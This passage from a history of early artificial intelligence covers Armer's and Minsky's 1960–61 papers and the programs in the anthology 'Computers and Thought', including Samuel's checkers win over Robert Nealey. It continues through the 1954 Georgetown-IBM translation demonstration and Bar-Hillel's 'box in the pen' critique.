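That was true, but it should not have reassured funders. A seven-letter version of the puzzle in the first section of this history also presents no insurmountable hurdle, but a 704 that tried every sequence would take 16,700 years to solve it. Funders need to know how computing time grows as problems get harder, and a proof that something is possible in principle doesn't show that.

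### Armer's plea for tolerance

Paul Armer's "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines," the most openly persuasive piece in the book, began as a talk at the 1960 bionics symposium. Armer wanted to improve the climate for research by persuading people who thought machine intelligence impossible to tolerate those who were trying to find out. He did not expect to change the skeptics' minds. One of them, the information retrieval specialist Mortimer Taube, published a book against the idea of thinking machines a year after the talk.

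Armer's main idea is that intelligence is a continuum with many dimensions. Each dimension is a scale for a different kind of mental performance, and people and machines both have a position on every scale. An IBM 704 could do about 4,000 multiplications in a second, far more than any person, but it could not follow a children's story. So there is no single threshold that a machine has to cross to count as intelligent. As Creative Computing put it, the question of how far along the continuum machines can go "is to be answered by research, not dogma".

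Much of the popular case against thinking machines is weaker if intelligence is a matter of degree. Nearly all people would fail to write a Shakespeare sonnet, so the common objection that no computer would write one doesn't show that computers can't think. In Armer's view, it shows only how far they still have to go on one scale of intelligence. Similarly, a program that can do just one thing lacks breadth, which is a real shortcoming but doesn't prove that it has no intelligence.

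Armer's continuum has a weakness, though, which became the centre of the dispute with the critics of the 1960s. Nothing guarantees that the methods behind a program's early progress will take it any further, although the idea of a continuum suggests that they will. A program might play respectable checkers by searching through moves, but the same method would not let it hold a conversation, where nobody can list the possible moves. Feigenbaum and Feldman used the continuum to describe progress in the whole field, so their account has the same weakness.

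Armer had begun with Leonardo da Vinci's remark that a bird is an instrument working by mathematical law, and that people can therefore reproduce it. He conceded that inventors wasted much effort on machines with flapping wings, but argued that an understanding of aerodynamic lift finally enabled people to fly, "even though the understanding was quite imperfect at first". If people could discover the laws of flight, he reasoned, they might also discover the information processes of the brain. In the version in Creative Computing, he concludes that there would then be "no reason why man won't be able to duplicate" human association, recognition and thought in a computer.

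The aircraft analogy is a reasonable answer to the claim that a thinking machine has to copy the brain cell by cell. But aircraft builders had one physical effect to understand, and they could measure it in a wind tunnel. In 1960 nobody knew whether thinking rests on a few general laws or on an enormous number of separate tricks and facts. Engineers later built language models that converse, write software and prove theorems without first understanding the brain, and they are still working out how the models do it.

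Armer also appealed to rivalry with the Soviet Union. He knew something about Soviet computing from touring its institutes in 1959 with a delegation of American specialists. Soviet ideologists had denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in the early 1950s, but by the time of the visit it was respectable and the Academy of Sciences had set up a council to promote it. Armer argued that if intelligent machines were possible, Americans who discouraged research on them were risking a good deal. This argument requires no predicted date and hardly any evidence that the research will succeed, since even a small chance that the other side gets there first may look worth guarding against. It suited Washington well three years after Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

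Armer also admitted that his own side's exaggerated claims about what computers could do had provoked a backlash, which explained part of the hostility he was complaining about. Writers on the first AI winter usually give the same explanation for the events of 1973 and 1974. Armer gave it in 1960, before ARPA had put any serious money into the field, and every student who used the anthology could read it.

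### Minsky's five problems

Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" appeared in the radio engineers' journal in January 1961. It is by far the book's most informative guide to how hard the subject looked to the people working on it. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, calls it "a status report for the field, four years in" and finds many later debates about the nature of intelligence already in it.

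Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" begins with an imaginary visitor to Earth who has heard both that mechanical brains may overwhelm humanity and that computers are hopelessly dull and literal. The visitor looks for these machines and finds only a few, which prove undistinguished theorems, sometimes beat their designers at games, or tell hand-printed letters apart. Minsky thought this was enough to justify the interest in them. He believed an era was about to begin that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate, but said his purpose was to describe the first steps, not to guess about the future.

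Minsky divided the work into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search comes first because a programmer can have the machine try possibilities even when nobody knows how to solve the problem. Minsky then showed that this is not enough, because there can be too many possibilities to try. Exploring every line of play would mean considering about 10⁴⁰ moves in checkers and about 10¹²⁰ in chess. Even a computer made from all the particles in the galaxy could not finish the chess calculation, so better hardware alone would not solve the field's problems. Minsky's account of this combinatorial explosion appeared in the book that served as the field's textbook, ten years before Lighthill made the problem the centre of his criticism.

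One way to search less is hill-climbing. The program changes one of its settings slightly, keeps the change if performance improves, and repeats, like a walker in fog who looks for a summit by always stepping upwards. The walker may end up on a minor hill, but Minsky was more worried about what he called the mesa phenomenon. In hard problems, most small changes make no difference and a few make an enormous one, so the walker wanders on a plateau with no slope to follow. Minsky's example was an experiment at IBM by Richard Friedberg, whose program tried to learn to write simple programs by altering instructions and checking whether the results improved. It learned a few trivial tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind guessing would have.

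Pattern recognition would help a program identify the type of problem it had, so that it tried only suitable methods. Most programs of the time checked a figure for a fixed list of features, such as a closed loop or a vertical line, and classified it by the results. Minsky accepted that this can work for single letters. It fails for a scene in which a rectangle contains a circle above a triangle, with something else to the right, because the list doesn't record how the parts are arranged. He argued that a machine has to divide such a scene into parts and describe their relations, much as a grammarian analyzes a sentence, but few programs could do anything like this.

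Minsky's discussion of learning named the credit-assignment problem, a term researchers still use. A program that wins a game of checkers has made many decisions, some good and some bad, and the result alone doesn't show which were which. He quoted Newell's doubt that "win, lose, or draw" contains enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Both favoured breaking the task into parts, each with its own measure of success. But someone would have to identify those parts, because most real tasks don't come already divided.

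Planning offered the biggest savings, and Minsky gave a calculation to prove it. Suppose that a problem has ten choices at each step and a solution twenty steps away. There are then 10 to the power 20 sequences to try. Now suppose that the program can identify four intermediate goals, evenly spaced, that lie on the way to the solution. It has five short searches to do, each four steps long, and each involves at most 10,000 sequences:

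10²⁰ = 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 sequences without the goals

5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 sequences with them

If an IBM 704 could try one sequence in the time it takes to do one addition, which is a generous assumption, the first search would take 76 million years and the second a little over a second. Minsky added that the saving would still be vast even if the program proposed a million wrong sets of goals before it found a right one. At the same rate, the 704 would take about two weeks to work through those million sets.

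The calculation is correct, and it explains why sensible people could look at 10 to the power 120 and remain optimistic. A good plan does prevent the combinatorial explosion, but only if the program can find the intermediate goals. A method that needed a billion attempts instead of a million would take about 38 years instead of two weeks. In the geometry and logic programs, people had supplied much of the knowledge of what a useful intermediate step looks like. Nobody had a general way for a machine to work this out in an unfamiliar subject.

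Minsky had mostly proposals to report on induction, the fifth area. A machine that deals with many kinds of problem needs a model of its surroundings so that it can predict the results of an action without taking it. To build the model, it has to draw general conclusions from limited experience. Philosophers had argued for centuries about what justifies such conclusions. Minsky was interested in a suggestion by Ray Solomonoff, another participant in the Dartmouth workshop, to treat the problem mathematically by giving more weight to simpler explanations, but nobody had turned it into a practical program.

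Near the end, Minsky conceded that he had discussed only shortcuts and classification techniques and had found nothing he could isolate as intelligence. He doubted that such a thing existed. He thought we use the word for performances that we respect but do not understand. He expected researchers to sooner or later combine many such devices into programs of great problem-solving ability, with no single device being the seat of intelligence.

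Minsky was much less cautious in dismissing neural networks. He described researchers working on nets as studying how far a machine could get with little built in at the start, and AI researchers as trying to use everything that people knew. He expected that these supposedly brain-like systems "will never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power with more deliberately designed machines, though they might make useful components. This is the plainest prediction in the paper, and it was wrong. The networks of 2026 owe their abilities to training, which he had underestimated, although a defender of Minsky could say that they are hardly minimal, since engineers design their structure with care and train them on much of what people have ever written.

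### How optimistic the book was

Few of the contributors predicted when future advances would come. The three papers that Simon co-wrote report what the programs did, where they failed and how long they took, but don't repeat the ten-year predictions from his 1957 speech. Samuel hoped that learning programs "may eventually be economically feasible" for real problems. The editors explicitly declined to promise human-level machines in the near future.

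Herbert Gelernter of IBM was an exception. He had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, and in the first of his two papers, from 1959, he observed that three years earlier most experts had thought such a machine would not exist by then. Now, he claimed, hardly any expert would dispute that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". No machine had done so by 1962, so the forecast had already failed when the anthology appeared. Gelernter's program used a diagram to discard most false statements at once, and he had not asked whether progress would continue in number theory, which has no diagrams.

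"Computers and Thought" was thus cautious about dates and very confident about direction. Hardly any contributor seems to have doubted that programs made of symbols and heuristics would lead to intelligence if people kept improving them, and the few pages about alternatives explain why a reader can ignore them. A funder who relied on the research papers alone would have had little reason to expect a thinking machine by 1970, but also no hint that the whole approach might stall.

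The field's careful authors were often also its reckless ones. Simon wrote a sober account of the Logic Theorist, but he also told a banquet that a computer would be chess champion by 1967. Minsky set out the obstacles in "Steps" and six years later expected them to be overcome within a generation. None of the obstacles had gone away by then, but ARPA had begun to supply large amounts of money and there were more working programs.

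### Reviews and later life

Edmund Berkeley, who edited the magazine Computers and Automation, wrote an editorial about the book in February 1964, titled *Computers and Thought*. He had been popularising the subject since his 1949 book about computers, *Giant Brains*. Also in 1964, the journal Management Science published a review by Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who had written on game theory and conflict. Rapoport and Michel's *Book Reviews* (1964), the column in which it appeared, lists the book at $7.95 for 535 pages and also reviews a handbook on long-range corporate planning, so managers were evidently among the expected readers. Feigenbaum kept a copy of Rapoport's manuscript, and the Stanford archive's record of it, *Review of Feigenbaum and Feldman, Computers and Thought anthology*, has the note "Great review of this early book", which suggests that the review was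 friendly.

Coverage in the general press was more dramatic. In October 1964 the business magazine Fortune published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?*, with a picture of Samuel working a computer's control panel in front of a checkerboard. In his own paper, Samuel did not claim that a computer would outwit people at anything other than checkers.

The anthology appeared in Russian, Japanese, Polish and Spanish translations, according to History of Information. It earned enough in royalties to establish the Computers and Thought Award, which the main international AI conference has given to young researchers since 1971. Feigenbaum's Stanford publication list shows that AAAI Press and the MIT Press reprinted the book in 1995, a few years into the second AI winter.

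## What the programs in the anthology could do

Most of the papers in "Computers and Thought" describe a program in enough detail for a reader to follow it through a problem by hand, and many report how long it ran and where it failed. Most of the programs searched through possibilities. A blind search would have failed, so they usually relied on knowledge of the subject that a person had written into the program.

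### Proofs in logic and geometry

The Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. In principle, a program could prove a theorem by deriving everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem turned up. Newell, Shaw and Simon named this the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed to them about as sensible as waiting for monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books. They estimated that the algorithm would take hundreds of thousands of years.

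Their program worked backwards instead. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield the theorem in one step, then tried to prove whatever was still missing. To prove "p implies p", for example, it could use the axiom that p implies (q or p), where q can be anything. It would then need to prove that (q or p) implies p. Another axiom is that (p or p) implies p, so substituting p for q completes the proof.

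In the main test, the program attempted the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. For each proof, it could use the five axioms and any earlier theorems. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each on the JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose steeply with each extra step in a proof. In most of the 14 failures, the program ran out of time or memory.

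The program also found a proof of theorem 2.85, from later in the chapter, that was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's own. The program's three makers wrote a short article with the Logic Theorist as co-author, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic was evidently unwilling to publish it, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the Logic Theorist turned out to be as good at proofs as a gifted human mathematician.

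The Logic Theorist worked on a chapter of *Principia Mathematica* whose logic is so simple that anyone can test a statement mechanically, by trying every combination of true and false for its letters. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for the IBM 704 that used a systematic procedure instead of heuristics. It proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the book's first five chapters in under three minutes of computing. Wang had not refuted Newell and Simon, who wanted to learn how people find proofs, not to get through the book quickly. But he had shown that the Logic Theorist's heuristics were unnecessary for the one job at which they had succeeded.

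Gelernter's geometry program, which ran on an IBM 704, also worked backwards, but it used diagrams as well as formulas. A person gave it the diagram for each problem as a list of coordinates. In one of its early proofs, point D lies on the line that halves the angle at B, and perpendiculars from D meet the two arms of the angle at A and C. The task is to prove that AD and CD are equal. They would be equal if both were as long as BD, but BD is clearly longer in the diagram, so a program with a diagram can discard that subgoal without trying to prove it. They would also be equal if they were matching sides of identical triangles. Triangles ABD and CBD look identical, and this is easy to prove because they share the side BD, their angles at B are equal, and each has a right angle.

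Gelernter's group estimated that the diagram cut the subgoals worth considering at each stage from about 1,000 to about five. The program solved dozens of problems from school textbooks and examinations, taking less than a minute on the easiest and many minutes on the hardest. When it got stuck, it could draw a new line between two points already in the diagram, which was enough to prove some of the harder theorems, but it could not produce more ambitious constructions.

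If somebody carelessly drew a triangle in the diagram with two equal sides, every false subgoal that depended on their equality would pass the check. This wasted time but produced no false proofs, because the program still had to prove every subgoal that passed. Like pupils, it did take some small facts from the diagram without proof, such as which of three points on a line lies in the middle.

Few subjects have anything like a geometry diagram. In *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving*, Reiter (1972) took Gelernter's program as a prototype and tried to generalise it so that a theorem prover could check its subgoals against any kind of model. Reiter still had to argue for the idea at length, although the program was by then 13 years old.

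### Integrals from a first-year examination

James Slagle wrote SAINT at MIT for his doctorate, which he finished in 1961. The program solved integrals, the calculus problems that reverse the process of finding a rate of change. First-year students learn a collection of tricks for these and try whichever looks promising.

SAINT had 26 standard forms whose answers it could look up. If a problem matched none of them, it applied any step that is always safe, such as splitting a sum into parts. Only then did it turn to heuristic steps, mostly substitutions of one variable for another, which might help or make things worse. Slagle's own illustration went roughly like this:

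```
∫ x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) dx
└─ put x = sin y  →  ∫ tan⁴ y dy
    ├─ rewrite as ∫ 1/cot⁴ y dy
    ├─ put u = tan(y/2)  →  a much longer fraction
    └─ put z = tan y  →  ∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz
        └─ divide  →  ∫ z² dz,  ∫ −1 dz  and  ∫ 1/(1 + z²) dz
```

The program needed only one of the three branches in the middle, but it had to solve all three of the integrals at the bottom. These are easy, and together they give (tan³ y)/3 − tan y + y, where y is the angle whose sine is x. SAINT chose the branch whose expression had the simplest structure, so it did not pursue the long fraction.

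Slagle tested SAINT on 54 problems from MIT's first-year final examinations and 32 of his own. It solved all of his and 52 of the examination problems. Those 52 took an average of two minutes each on an IBM 7090. It failed on the integrals of x√(1 + x) and cos √x. Both become manageable when a new variable replaces the square root, but SAINT's rules did not lead it to that substitution.

This was the best examination result of any program in the book, and it depended surprisingly little on search. According to MIT lecture slides from 2019, SAINT created an average of 4.7 subgoals for each examination problem it solved and left only 0.8 of them unused. No search tree went deeper than seven levels, and a typical expression had just one applicable rule. SAINT avoided a combinatorial explosion because Slagle had put enough calculus into its rules to leave it few choices. Later work extended this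 approach by adding more and more mathematics. Joel Moses, another MIT student, finished a program called SIN in 1967 that recognised more types of integral at sight and searched even less. SIN led to the algebra software that scientists use today.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted the General Problem Solver (GPS) to separate its problem-solving method from knowledge of any particular subject. The method was means-ends analysis. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked out an important difference, and looked in a table for an operator (a permitted action) that reduced that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operator, it set a subgoal of making the operator applicable and used the same method on that subgoal.

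Its makers explained this with the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where he wants them to be is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that he needs one, so he has to telephone them first.

One problem in the anthology is to turn the statement "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" by the rules of logic. The real program had about a dozen rules. Three are enough to show the table:

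| Difference | Operator that reduces it |
|---|---|
| The parts are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| There is an "if" where the goal has an "or" | Rewrite "if not A, then B" as "A or B" |
| There is a letter that the goal lacks | Keep one side of an "and" and drop the other |

The goal has the same three letters as the starting statement, so the last row never comes into play. The other two solve the problem in three steps:

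| Current statement | Difference from the goal | Result of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | (if not P, then Q) and R |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "If" instead of "or" | (P or Q) and R |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | (Q or P) and R |

With other tables, the same procedure could handle a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, because nothing in it is specific to logic. But it needs a table, and in these experiments people wrote it. They had already done a good part of the thinking by working out which differences matter in the subject and which actions reduce them.

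To test GPS as a theory of human thinking, Newell and Simon gave the program and a student the same logic problem. The student talked aloud while working, and they compared the transcript with a record of the program's steps. The two were similar over long stretches, but at one point the student considered two forms of a rule together, while GPS took them one at a time. Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have gone through them separately and reported both results at once. That is possible, but the theory is hard to test if researchers can explain away mismatches like this.

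### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel's checkers program chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on for a few moves. The search could rarely reach the end of a game, so the program scored the positions where the search stopped. It then worked backward from those scores to the current position, choosing the highest-scoring move at each of its own turns and the lowest-scoring one at each of its opponent's.

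The score came from a formula that multiplied features of the position by weights and added the results. Suppose there are only two features, and each extra piece counts for 4 points and each extra available move for 1. A player one piece ahead but with three fewer available moves than the opponent scores 4 − 3 = 1.

Samuel's best idea was a way to improve the weights without a teacher. Suppose the position just described scores 1, but looking several moves ahead shows that it leads to positions worth about −2. The deeper look is more reliable, so the first score must have been too high. Samuel kept the weight for pieces fixed, to give the program what he called a sense of direction, so the correction has to change the weight for moves. If each move counts for 2 points instead of 1, the position scores 4 − 6 = −2, which matches the deeper look. The real program had 38 features, used 16 of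 them at a time, and adjusted their weights gradually over many positions while it played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. When the learner won, the copy took over its weights. Features that proved useless went to the back of a queue, and others replaced them.

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after eight to ten hours of play a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it. He also tried memorisation, in which the program stored positions with the scores it had computed for them. With about 53,000 positions stored, that version played openings very well and recognised many won and lost endings, but it was weak in the middle game. He rated it a better-than-average novice.

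Samuel's program did learn, and his method of correcting an earlier estimate with a later one is still used. But Samuel devised the 38 features himself. The program could learn how much each one mattered but could not discover new ones.

### The game against Robert Nealey

For the anthology, Feigenbaum and Feldman asked Samuel for an appendix with his program's best game. In 1962 he arranged for the program to play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program won, and the anthology includes the game. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players".

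Nealey was neither. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose checkers program Chinook won a world title in the 1990s, re-examined the game and its background in a 1997 book, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces his findings. Nealey won the Connecticut championship in 1966, four years after the game, but no recognised master had ever won that event. He did not play in the national championship or the other leading tournaments, and seems to have made his name by beating local players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him only a "self-described" master.

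The play was also weaker than the reports of it. In Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until White's 16th move, when Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving up anything in return. On its 25th move, the program made a blunder that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance and lost. The win was still a respectable result for the program, but neither Samuel nor Nealey recognized the blunder. In his notes in the anthology, Samuel calls the move a masterstroke. Nealey wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep", and that no human being had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

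Newspapers reported that a computer had beaten a master, and people wondered how soon machines would be smarter than they were. IBM had known for years that the program was good publicity. Before IBM showed it to shareholders in 1956, the company's president, Thomas Watson, correctly predicted that the demonstration would raise the share price by fifteen points.

Later matches got much less attention. In a rematch the following year, Nealey typed his moves on cards and mailed them to IBM's research centre, and the six games took more than five months. The program now ran on an IBM 7094, which did 15 million additions a minute, and it looked between six and twenty moves ahead. Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 IBM helped to pay for the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, on condition that both men also play the program. Each man played it four times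 and won every game rather easily.

Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that his new methods had greatly improved the program, but that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters". In an epilogue to the project, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he described the earlier work as flawed by two basic assumptions that no longer seemed tenable.

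By then most people who had heard of the program believed that it had mastered checkers. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that the game would be "completely decidable" within ten years, but it was 2007 before Schaeffer's team did the calculation and found that perfect play leads to a draw. In the 1970s several magazines claimed that computers were already unbeatable at checkers. Researchers moved on to chess and, in the University of Alberta's account, largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. The exaggeration also cost Schaeffer funding. When he asked an official of Canada's main science funder in 1992 why it had rejected his proposal, the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

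### Questions about baseball and families

Green, Wolf and colleagues, in *Baseball*, described a program that answered questions in ordinary English about one season of the American League. It stored the month, day, place, teams and score of every game. Given a question on punched cards, it looked up each word in a dictionary, divided the sentence into phrases, and found the subject and object. It then boiled the question down to a list of specifications. For "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" the list is:

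```
Place = ?
Team  = Red Sox
Month = July
Day   = 7
```

The program then searched the records for a game that fit. For ambiguous words like "Boston", which can mean the city or the Red Sox, the dictionary entry pointed to a small routine that chose the meaning based on the rest of the sentence. The program treated words like "did" and "the" as meaningless.

A harder question was "On how many days in July did eight teams play?" To answer it, the program first had to answer an unstated question about which teams played on each day. It listed the teams for every day in July and counted them, then searched this list for days with a count of eight and counted those days.

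The Baseball program could not answer "Did the Red Sox ever win six games in a row?", because it had no way to handle facts about sequences. It also could not process sentences that had more than one clause or contained the words "and", "or", "not", "most" or "highest". Green and colleagues regarded these restrictions as temporary. They were less confident about ambiguous questions, such as whether the Red Sox won most of their games in July. This could mean whether they won most of the games they played in July, or whether most of their wins that season came in July, and they knew of five meanings altogether. Choosing among them requires knowing why somebody is asking. Green's group wrote that this problem "remains largely unsolved", and suggested that the computer might ask the questioner which meaning was intended.

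Robert Lindsay's program, from Carnegie, took its facts from statements it read rather than from a finished table. Its vocabulary was Basic English, a simplified form of the language. It parsed each sentence and entered any family relationships in a family tree, ignoring everything else. If it read that Jim is Mary's brother and that Mary's father is Sam, it could answer that Sam is Jim's father without having been given that fact. It needed no rule for this, because putting Jim next to Mary in the tree also put him under Sam.

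The tree also limited the program, which could not have answered whether Mary is older than Jim because the tree had no place for ages. Even some family relationships caused difficulty. In a sentence about Joe's aunt Jane, she might be a sister of his mother or of his father, and a tree with definite branches has no good way to record that uncertainty.

### Letters, factory work and a bank's investments

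Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler wrote the program that depended least on its makers' knowledge of the subject. It took shapes on a 20-by-20 grid and slid small 5-by-5 patterns across the whole image to find where they matched. It made these patterns itself, either at random or by copying part of a shape it was given. It gave more weight to patterns that helped tell shapes apart and replaced those that did not. In this way it learned to recognise hand-printed letters, and it could also be applied to simple drawings and pictures of speech sounds without any change to its rules.

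Like Uhr and Vossler's program, the convolutional networks that took over image recognition in the 2010s are based on small patterns that slide across an image and get their weights from training. Uhr and Vossler's program had only one layer of these patterns, so it could not build complicated features out of simple ones. Still, it invented its own features, which Samuel's program could not do. The editors included it even though they left neural networks out of the book.

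Fred Tonge's program dealt with the real industrial problem of dividing a factory's small jobs among as few workers as possible. Some jobs had to come before others, and each worker had to finish before the next product arrived. The program first grouped related jobs into larger ones, then assigned whole groups to workers, breaking up a group only when it did not fit. Finally, it moved jobs between workers to even out the load. It did not guarantee the smallest possible number of workers, but a factory manager does not need that guarantee. His 70-job example became a standard test for later programs.

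Geoffrey Clarkson spent months with a bank officer who invested money for trusts, recorded him talking through his decisions, and turned what he heard into rules for a program. Researchers built the expert systems of the 1980s in much the same way. Clarkson's program first decided whether a client needed growth or income, then went down the bank's list of approved shares and rejected any that failed a series of tests. Clarkson tried it on four accounts from 1960. For one of them, the program and the officer each picked five companies, and four were the same. This is impressive, though the comparison covers only one man and a few portfolios. It also measures only how well the program imitated the officer, so it doesn't show whether his investments were any good.

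### What the results left open

All these programs worked in small, closed worlds. A checkers program never meets a piece that is not in the rules, and BASEBALL took questions only about baseball. In most cases people had also decided beforehand which facts mattered. Slagle chose the integration rules, Samuel the features, and Lindsay the shape of the family tree. Within these worlds, several programs did better than outsiders had thought possible. But SAINT's score of 52 out of 54 in calculus measured only how well it did calculus, not how much work the next subject would take. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus soon made that gap central to his case against the field.

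The programs' makers tended to expect that the next subject would be manageable. Samuel wrote that his principles of machine learning were "of course, applicable to many other situations", and he was right about the principles. Green and colleagues foresaw "no important difficulty" in adding "and", "or" and "not" to BASEBALL. They thought that most of the program would carry over unchanged to a new subject such as voting records, but they conceded that each subject would probably need special routines. If so, a program that covered many subjects would consist mostly of these routines, and people would have to write them for each subject.

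GPS was the only program in the book designed to answer this objection. In the late 1960s, George Ernst and Newell tested a revised version and got it to work on eleven kinds of problem, including integrals, the disc puzzle and a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. No earlier program had shown such generality. But every problem was small, and Ernst and Newell had to find a suitable description of each one and write it out for the program. According to an account excerpted by Taylor & Francis, GPS could solve simple problems but "did not scale up" because of the combinatorial explosion.

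## Machine translation and the ALPAC report, 1954–1966

Machine translation, the use of computers to turn text in one language into another, received large government grants several years before the AI laboratories did, and lost them several years earlier. "Computers and Thought" left it out, but machine translation researchers ran into a problem that the makers of BASEBALL also left unsolved: choosing the right meaning can take knowledge that is not in the sentence.

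### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them to an IBM 701, the predecessor of the 704. The machine printed English translations within seconds, and the New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page the next day. Hutchins reconstructs the event in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* from press reports and the builders' later accounts. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project with IBM. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules.

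The system had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, many of them only word stems or endings. IBM mentioned "more than sixty" sentences in its press release, and Garvin later published 49 of them. Most were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". Reporters preferred the few on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

Each entry offered at most two English equivalents and had code numbers attached. A code on one word made the program check for a certain code on a neighbouring word, and the result settled which equivalent to print and in what order. One of the journalists' favourites was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*:

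| Russian | English in the dictionary | How the program chose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Only one choice | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal, or angle | The ending -a has code 222, which selects the second | angle |
| -a | of, or nothing | The word before lacks code 23, so "of" goes in front of the noun | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Only one choice | is determined |
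| otnoshyenyi- | relation, or the relation | The next word has code 25, which selects the second | the relation |
| -yem | by, or nothing | No code 23 on the word before, so "by" goes in front | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of, or nothing | As for -a | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of, or nothing | As for -a | of arc |
| k | to, or for | The next word has code 221, which selects the first | to |
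| radyius- and -u | radius; to, or nothing | The word before has code 23, so the ending adds nothing | radius |

The machine had no real ambiguity to resolve in choosing between "coal" and "angle", the choice that impressed the newspapers, because these are two separate words in Russian and their endings distinguish them here. Elsewhere Garvin attached codes that gave the right answer. He gave the name Vladimir code 241 and the word for law code 242, so that the same verb was translated as "appears" after Vladimir and "constitutes" after law. This produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but the codes would have failed on a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director, which uses the same verb.

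The sentences included no negatives or questions, and none had more than one clause. Hutchins thinks the program really did translate the chemistry sentences and could have translated others with the same patterns, but that Garvin had tailored the codes for the other sentences to the demonstration. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

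Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He also predicted that within five years, perhaps three, computer translation in important fields of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Reporters quoted his estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Few reported the press release's remark that even this small system needed two and a half times as many instructions as a simulation of a guided missile's flight.

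### Why defence and intelligence agencies paid

American officials worried that they knew little about what was happening in the Soviet Union, and few American scientists could read Russian. A machine that translated Soviet journals into English would have been valuable even if the English was clumsy.

The demonstration also started a small race with the Soviet Union. Dmitri Panov, a Soviet computing official, apparently saw the system at IBM in early 1954, and by 1956 his institute in Moscow had a prototype that translated from English. Hutchins (2004) reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that Georgetown got no official support until June 1956, and that Soviet interest seemed at the time to have prompted that support. The grant came formally from the National Science Foundation (NSF), but the money came from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was a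 friend of Dostert.

*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), has the best figures for the whole effort. By 1965 the Defense Department had spent $11.9 million on machine translation research, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million, a total of $19.8 million, or more than 2,600 times the cost of the Dartmouth workshop. The Air Force alone spent $9.6 million, and from February 1964 it ran a translation system every working day at a base in Ohio.

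### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, became the first paid researcher in machine translation when MIT hired him in 1951 to survey the field's prospects. He organised its first conference the next year, but by the end of the decade he was its best-known critic. In his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, he called it unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. By high quality he meant the standard of an average human translator, who also makes mistakes.

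Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his case on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy finds the toy box he has been looking for. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where a small child plays. English speakers choose the enclosure at once, probably without noticing the ambiguity.

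To tell which kind of pen is meant, readers rely on knowledge that isn't in the text: roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and that a thing has to be smaller than whatever it is inside. Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. A bigger dictionary would only list both. The surrounding words aren't enough either, since "The pen was in the box" has the same words and there the pen is for writing.

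Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to put the knowledge into the machine, because the program would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and there is no end to the facts that people know or can work out when they need them. A programmer could add a code for pens and boxes, much as Garvin had done for Vladimir, but the next text would need a different one.

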